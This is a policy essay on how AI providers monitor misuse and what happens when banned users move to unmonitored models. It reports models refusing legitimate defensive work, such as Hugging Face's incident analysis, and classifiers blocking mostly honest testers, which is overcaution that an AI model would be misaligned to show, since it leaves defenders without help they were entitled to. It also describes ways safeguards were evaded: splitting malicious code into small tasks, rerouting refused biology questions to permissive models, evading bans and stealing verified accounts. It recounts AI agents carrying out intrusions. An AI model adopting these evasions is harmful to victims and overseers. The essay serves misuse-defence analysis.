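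This case probably makes monitoring look worse than it is, because a hacker whom Anthropic banned on the first day would not have left 1,000 sessions to study. The Claude installation was also stolen from a software developer who had used it for months to build websites, so the account's history looked harmless for a long time. Both models were also at least a generation old. Anthropic has since added safeguards that block prohibited hacking requests in real time on its most capable models, and in September it reported no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos. That could mean the new safeguards work, or that the remaining misuse is harder to spot.

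Researchers at Cisco Talos have collected a larger set of logs, which tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini left on hackers' computers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers, too, got past the models' safeguards easily. But this sample has the same bias, because people whom a provider stops early leave few logs.

### Why is intent so hard to see?

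Security testers ask AI models for much the same help as criminals do, and OALABS Research doubts that even people can reliably tell the two apart. Its researchers triggered several of Claude's safeguards while building a tool to read the hacker's logs.

A provider can easily block more honest users than criminals. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests for help with break-ins, 9,900 from security testers and 100 from criminals. If its classifier blocks half of the criminals' requests and only 10% of the testers', it blocks 50 criminal requests and 990 honest ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are honest. The OALABS researchers oppose broader refusals because they think these would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restrictive models. They are probably right about ordinary hacking, where the substitutes are already good.

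Openly malicious requests are easier to judge. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine times out of ten when an Iranian group asked it for openly malicious code. The safeguards worked less consistently once the group split the work into small tasks.

In other cases, the harm doesn't appear in any single conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as a human match. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas that talked to at least 25,000 people. Each request looked as if it came from an ordinary role-play product, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time would have little to flag. Investigators could recognise the scam because they could look at the whole operation.

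Monitoring seems to work better when the subject itself is a warning sign. In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because its classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, the researcher had spent several weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models on offer. Anthropic estimates that these models provided limited help, mostly clerical work on data and study design. The capability gap between them and the stronger models reduced the help, and Anthropic could still see the requests because the researcher had stayed on its service.

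### What a provider learns by watching

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. It attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few.

Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out because it let Claude carry out whole stages of an attack, while people set the direction and controlled the final theft of data. A victim could have seen the scans and logins, but probably couldn't have told which decisions were made by a person and which by an AI.

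Anthropic published the case in November 2025. By September 2026, it was seeing the same method among every kind of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone criminals. The first report therefore gave defenders who read it some months' warning before the method became common, which a count of bans alone would not have done.

Anthropic says it also contacted victims, governments and other companies about attackers it links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One of these attackers broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Such customers may find no trace of a break-in on their own systems, so they could first learn of the theft from the AI provider. The warning may come too late to stop the theft, since one of the group's intrusions went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's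 cloud systems in about three hours. But the warning still gives victims time to replace passwords and prepare for extortion.

Police can sometimes identify an attacker from a provider's logs, which they usually can't do from the attacked company's logs. The OALABS hacker asked Claude to help edit a CV that included a full name, education history and LinkedIn profile, and later confirmed a home internet address. The hacked companies would have seen only an attack from somebody else's server. But the evidence is useful only if somebody looks for it, and in this case it came to light because the server's owner looked.

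Providers can pass technical traces, such as web addresses and account details, to other companies. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details that could help them recognise the dating apps in their stores. OpenAI's tip about propagandists who had returned to its service led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya that was using Claude to produce fake grassroots posts. Sharing matters because threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, as OpenAI wrote in February 2026, and a company that sees only the harmless part of an operation may need a rival's help to recognise the rest.

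AI providers also see some operations before anyone else does. A social media company notices propaganda when people post it, but Anthropic may see the same group planning its campaign and writing the posts. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and says it did so before the sites found a real audience. The sites might well have failed to find one without the ban, because Anthropic also observes that most propaganda of this kind attracts few readers.

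In May 2026, Google reported finding what it believes is the first zero-day exploit that an attacker developed with AI, probably the same attack on two-factor authentication that The Next Web described. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding it early may have prevented this. But Google may not have found it by monitoring Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on the company's own research and on Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for customers.

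### What disappears when the user leaves

Three of Anthropic's cases show what a provider stops seeing once it has banned a user.

| User | What Anthropic learned | What continued after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Three rocket and missile programmes, and an apparently failed test | An offline simulation toolkit that doesn't need Claude |
| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | The design of a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The system itself, which runs on local models |
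| Platform serving virologists in unsupported countries | Research that could make a virus more dangerous | Access through new accounts, and through other companies' models |

Within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, the Yemeni engineers were asking Claude why it had failed. Few intelligence services could learn of a failed weapons test that quickly. Without Claude, the group will probably write guidance software more slowly, and that delay may well be worth the loss of information. But if its next rocket fails, its engineers will look for the fault with their offline tools, and Anthropic won't hear about it.

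In Mali, the ban came after the consultant had already used Claude to build the surveillance system, which writes a report on any phone number the intelligence service enters. Anthropic stopped the consultant's engineering work, but it could not switch off the finished system or see whom it targets.

The virology platform's operator regained access within days of the ban, then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic saw this change as it was being made because Claude wrote much of the code, but the company will not see the answers users get from the other models.

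Staying on a hosted service doesn't guarantee visibility either. The same platform used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep customers' messages. Companies have good reasons to want this, such as protecting trade secrets, but it leaves investigators with little to read afterwards.

Attackers leave some evidence behind. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, for example, lists a later edition of Google's threat tracker that covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. But break-ins and malware rarely reveal an operation while attackers are still preparing it.

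### When a defender gets the refusal

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, its staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

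The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers. With AI, they completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face, which didn't yet know what the attacker was, complained that no usage policy bound the attacker while safeguards blocked its defence. OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had driven the intrusion. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether monitoring stops criminals, though it is good evidence that monitoring can hinder a defender.

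That harm grows with the capability gap, as the benefit does, because losing access to the best model sets both criminals and defenders back further when the gap is wide. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in CAISI's hacking tests, so Hugging Face lost some capability but still finished the job. With a gap of two years, the refusals might have left it with days of manual work while the stolen credentials were still valid.

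Hugging Face was also better prepared than most victims would be, because it is an AI company with its own servers and staff who know how to run a very large model. A hospital or a small manufacturer could hardly set one up in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a local model beforehand. Using a local model also keeps stolen passwords and attack data in-house, which can be a reason to use one even if no hosted provider refuses to help. Hugging Face stresses that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

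### Checking the person instead of the request

If a request doesn't reveal whether the user is a criminal or a tester, the provider can check who is asking. Under a verified-access programme, users prove their identity or professional role, and the provider relaxes some safeguards for them. The provider can still monitor their requests, which it couldn't do if they switched to a local model.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals keep using its models for work that both attackers and defenders do. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with lower safeguards, and that OpenAI recommends it as a starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Blue covers malware analysis and incident response, the kind of work Hugging Face had needed help with a month earlier. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber,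 which has more training in finding and exploiting flaws and is less likely to refuse. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that only "trusted customer partners" can use it.

In the earlier example, such a programme would greatly reduce the harm to honest users. Suppose it verifies testers who account for 90% of the honest requests, and no criminals. The public classifier would then screen only 990 honest requests and block 99 of them, down from 990 blocked without the programme. The provider could also use a much stricter classifier. If it blocked 90% of the criminals' requests and 40% of the remaining honest ones, it would stop 90 criminal requests instead of 50, and block 396 honest ones instead of 990.

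It is unclear how many defenders these programmes reach, since neither company seems to have published how many users it has verified or applicants it has rejected. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, so price may not be the main obstacle. Companies that never apply can still benefit, because OpenAI lets approved partners build its models into their own security products and services. Its *Daybreak Defense Network* lists Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Darktrace among the companies that use its models. A small business might therefore get the help of a restricted model through a security product it already pays for.

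Defenders who want direct access should probably apply before they need it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face can spread over a weekend, when an application might sit unread. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software may also find it harder than a company's security team to prove their role.

Verified accounts are also attractive targets because a thief who steals one may avoid the normal safeguards that apply to ordinary accounts. Anthropic has seen criminals try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. If a programme had 10,000 members and criminals took over one account in a thousand each year, ten attackers a year would get the more permissive version.

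Biology poses a harder problem, because a user's credentials may be genuine and the work still dangerous. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities in the field. Yet the people in those cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm. An employment check would have confirmed what they said about themselves, at least for those who named their real institutions. Anthropic therefore also wants to keep enough data to notice misuse by people who have passed the checks.

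The same can happen in security. One attacker whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies, which the attacker was also extorting. A provider checking applicants could have taken those payments as proof of honest work.

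## Can monitoring be extended, or the gap kept open?

An AI company can check and ban only its own customers, and anyone it turns away can still use the unmonitored option. Several other measures affect that option or the systems attackers target. Each changes a different quantity in the choice model, where s_H is the chance of success with the best monitored model and s_U is the chance with the unmonitored option.

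| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Monitoring by companies that host open-weight models | Lowers s_U for people who rent a model |
| Identity checks shared between providers | Stops a banned user from retrying on another closed model |
| Blocking distillation, delaying weights | Slows the growth of s_U |
| Filtering training data | Holds s_U down for one kind of harm |
| Strengthening targets | Lowers s_H and s_U together |

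### When the host keeps watch

Tse and colleagues think that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the main parties still able to check customers and monitor use are the platforms that distribute the model and the companies that deploy it. How much this could achieve depends on how many attackers rent instead of using their own hardware.

Suppose 100 fraudsters use an open-weight model that gives each a 25% chance of doing $100,000 of harm. Seventy rent access to it from hosts, and thirty run it on their own machines. If every host drove its fraudsters out, and the best model those seventy could run themselves gave each a 10% chance, the expected harm would fall from $2.5 million to $1.45 million. But if one host offering the original model didn't monitor, all seventy could go there, and the expected harm would stay at $2.5 million.

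Cost is probably not what stops hosts from monitoring. The Next Web reports that the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could run something like it next to the main model. Yet when Epoch AI's researchers built Firefox exploits with GLM-5.3, none of the hosts they used blocked a request. Some hosts may have kept logs, which could still help the police after an attack.

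Aggregators, which pass customers' requests on to many hosts, make monitoring harder. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user. A host behind such a service can't tell whether a hundred suspicious requests came from one customer or a hundred.

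Developers can use a model's licence to impose conditions on hosts. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3's licence requires a company that sells access to the model to pass a Z.ai security review if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. This exempts small hosts, among which an attacker would be most likely to find one that doesn't monitor use. The licence also covers only the full 753-billion-parameter model. Z.ai released a 320-billion-parameter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions.

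### What do governments require?

The official rules cover developers in much more detail than hosts. Under the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, as Tse and colleagues describe them, the developer of an openly licensed model with "systemic risk" has to evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Another company takes on the developer's role if its modifications significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Someone who strips out the safeguards and sells access to the result might therefore inherit these duties, but a host that serves the original model unchanged would not inherit them this way.

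China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a safety framework that covers open-weight models, last updated in September 2026. The committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn people about the risks of downloaded models and state which uses they prohibit. A list of prohibited uses will do little to stop criminals. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web, also says that China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. Chinese hosts may therefore filter a lot without catching many attackers.

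In the United States, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models. The Next Web reported in the summer that the framework did not yet cover open-weight models. None of these rules, as Tse and colleagues and The Next Web describe them, requires a host to check its customers' requests for misuse.

### Making a ban count elsewhere

Closed models also compete with one another, so a user banned from one may switch to another instead of to an open-weight model. Suppose four companies offer equally good models and each stops 40% of fraud attempts. A fraudster stopped by one company tries the next, and turns to an unmonitored model only after all four have stopped the attempt. If the companies' detection systems work independently, all four stop the same attempt 2.6% of the time.

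| Success rate on unmonitored option | Harm prevented, separate bans | Harm prevented, shared bans |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $640 | $10,000 |
| 25% | $128 | $2,000 |

If companies share bans, monitoring becomes about 16 times as valuable in this example, though it still prevents little when the unmonitored option is good. The real improvement would be smaller, because different companies' classifiers will often flag the same requests.

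To share bans, companies need a way to recognise a person whom another company has banned. They could compare identity documents or payment details, but so far they mostly exchange technical traces. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) proposes that the US government give AI companies clear permission under competition law to share information about fraudulent accounts. An existing exemption for cybersecurity information was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

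Resellers can defeat even a strict identity check, because the check identifies only the person who opened the account. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic has since tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, the groups fraudsters most often posed as.

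Shared bans would also make mistakes more serious. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on appeal in the second half of 2025, and with a shared list each of those people could have lost access to every leading model. Everyone else, including people with embarrassing medical questions and critics of their own government, could no longer use the best models anonymously.

### Can companies stop rivals from learning from their models?

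Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is a normal technique that companies use to make small versions of their own models. But if a developer distils a closed model and publishes the result, people can use some of the closed model's abilities without being monitored.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, so a single account could pass for a fairly busy customer. The requests also looked innocent, and Anthropic's example is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic therefore looks for tens of thousands of near-copies of a prompt, spread over hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill. Distillation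 should be easier to catch than hacking, because a hacker may need only a few requests.

Catching distillers didn't stop them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's later counts:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million in three months |
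| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million in three months |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |

Anthropic may simply have got better at spotting them, but an eighty-fold rise for DeepSeek is hard to explain by detection alone.

It is much less clear how far this has shortened the lag. The three American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Their evidence for DeepSeek has an obvious problem, though, because they list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) better supports the claim that distillation is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American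 models' output.

China's Ministry of Commerce calls the accusations groundless and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts on them, according to the state newspaper article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry says that companies everywhere distil one another's models. Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk said much the same in court and admitted that his own company had distilled OpenAI's models.

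In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert responds to Anthropic's February report. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert's own team trained its Olmo 3 model on 20 billion tokens of this kind. So the two companies had enough to improve their models noticeably, though Lambert doubts that the effect on the lag would be easy to measure.

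Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters most when a model enters a new field. The developer starts by training the model on copied answers, then improves it through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the copied answers contribute less to the final result. Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have helped Kimi K3, although the American agencies say Moonshot used it to develop that model.

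Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If applied to Lambert's upper estimate, a 90% cut would leave 40 billion tokens, which is still twice Olmo 3's set, so it might achieve little. A 99% cut would leave 4 billion and might achieve quite a lot.

The defences concentrate on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results of Anthropic's own test. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. This 8.6-point difference is larger than the six points between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, which suggests that hiding the reasoning matters. But the result comes from one public benchmark, and reinforcement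 learning might later close much of the difference.

Distillers can also switch models, as attackers do. Anthropic warns that distillers only need to find another company's less protected model, and Lambert points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Some open-weight models may already be good enough to teach, and no company can cut off access to those. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese companies, mainly the smaller independent ones.

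American politicians have treated distillation largely as theft. The White House issued a memorandum on it in April 2026, and a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would allow sanctions. Sokhansanj thinks "theft" is the wrong word, because distillers never obtain the weights and mostly see what any customer could see. Distillers' legal position is weaker when they use false accounts to get around a ban. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to measure how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities before Congress goes further, which seems sensible because current estimates differ so widely.

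### What did Z.ai's two-week delay achieve?

A developer can also lengthen the lag by delaying the release of its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August, after two weeks of safety tests with selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai waited because the model, which it had trained to find software flaws, also turned out to be much better at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

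The two-week delay was short compared with the 43 days the median organisation takes to fix a known flaw. It was also incomplete, because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash while it was still testing the full model, and customers could already use the full model through Z.ai's own service. The delay could therefore hinder an attacker only if Z.ai monitored that service well, and in Epoch AI's later experiment Z.ai blocked nothing.

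The tests could still have been worthwhile if they had found a reason not to publish, because whether to publish is the last decision a developer can make about its weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, also suggest letting only approved users download a model. This restriction would last longer than a two-week delay, but a single approved user could leak the file.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

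If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, s_U can stay low for one kind of harm while the model improves at everything else. Filtering withstands hostile fine-tuning better than attempts to remove the knowledge after training. Researchers have reversed such removal by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues add that filtered models do no worse on unrelated tasks.

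A filtered model can still use dangerous information if a user pastes in the right scientific papers or connects the model to a search tool. Filtering should therefore hinder a novice who doesn't know what to look for much more than it hinders a trained biologist.

Filtering training data is also less promising for hacking. GLM-5.3 got better at exploiting flaws by practising on tasks that rewarded it for success, so removing texts about hacking from its training data might not have prevented the improvement. Ordinary programming teaches many of the same skills, and a developer can't leave it out when training a model it wants to sell to programmers.

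Even in biology, filtering works only if nearly every leading developer does it, because one capable unfiltered model is enough to defeat it. Unfiltered models that are already public will stay available, so filtering can keep s_U from rising but can't lower it.

### Who pays for a wider gap?

Lengthening the lag also affects people who use open-weight models lawfully, and Tse and colleagues list many such users. Some organisations have sensitive data that must stay on their own premises, and some places lack a reliable internet connection. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need its weights, which companies with closed models rarely share. Speakers of small languages may depend on someone adapting an open-weight model, because large companies see no profit in supporting their language.

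Defenders have another reason to want models that nobody can withdraw. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, believes that the systems that stopped that attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He is probably right about victims that, unlike Hugging Face, can't run a large model themselves.

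Keeping the gap open also protects the position of the leading companies. Sokhansanj warns that power would become still more concentrated if those companies, having trained their models on everybody else's writing, could stop others from learning from those models. Anthropic would gain commercially if its rivals were weaker, so its warnings about them deserve some suspicion, but it says it has turned away meaningful revenue from distillers.

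These objections are strongest against measures that hold back open-weight models in general. A broad ban on distillation would slow medical and language research along with hacking, for an uncertain gain in safety. Filtering a narrow part of biology out of training data, or testing a model for two weeks before release, burdens lawful users far less.

### Making attacks harder with any model

Stronger defences reduce harm even when there is no capability gap. In the fraud example, if the unmonitored model is as good as the hosted one, monitoring prevents nothing and each attempt does $30,000 of harm on average. If banks' checks halve the chance of success with either model, that average falls to $15,000. The checks also work against fraudsters who never use AI.

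Better defences can even make monitoring more valuable. In the earlier example, where a break-in is a chain of operations, the best model gets 2.5% of operations wrong and the weak one 10%. Suppose monitoring forces an attacker with 100 targets to switch from the best model to the weak one.

| Operations needed per break-in | Break-ins with the best model | Break-ins with the weak model | Break-ins that monitoring prevents |
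|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | 59 | 29 |
| 20 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 60 | 22 | 0.2 | 22 |

When the companies improve their security so that a break-in takes 20 operations instead of five, the weak model's success rate falls the most. Monitoring then prevents more break-ins than before, and far fewer happen despite it. At 60 operations, monitoring prevents fewer, but only because even the best model usually fails.

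Many of the improvements are familiar. The ARTEX attackers mostly used old weaknesses such as poor administrator passwords, which a company can fix without knowing anything about AI. In biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA works the same way whether the customer used Claude, a local model or a textbook. But as with hosts, a determined buyer only has to find one supplier that doesn't screen orders.
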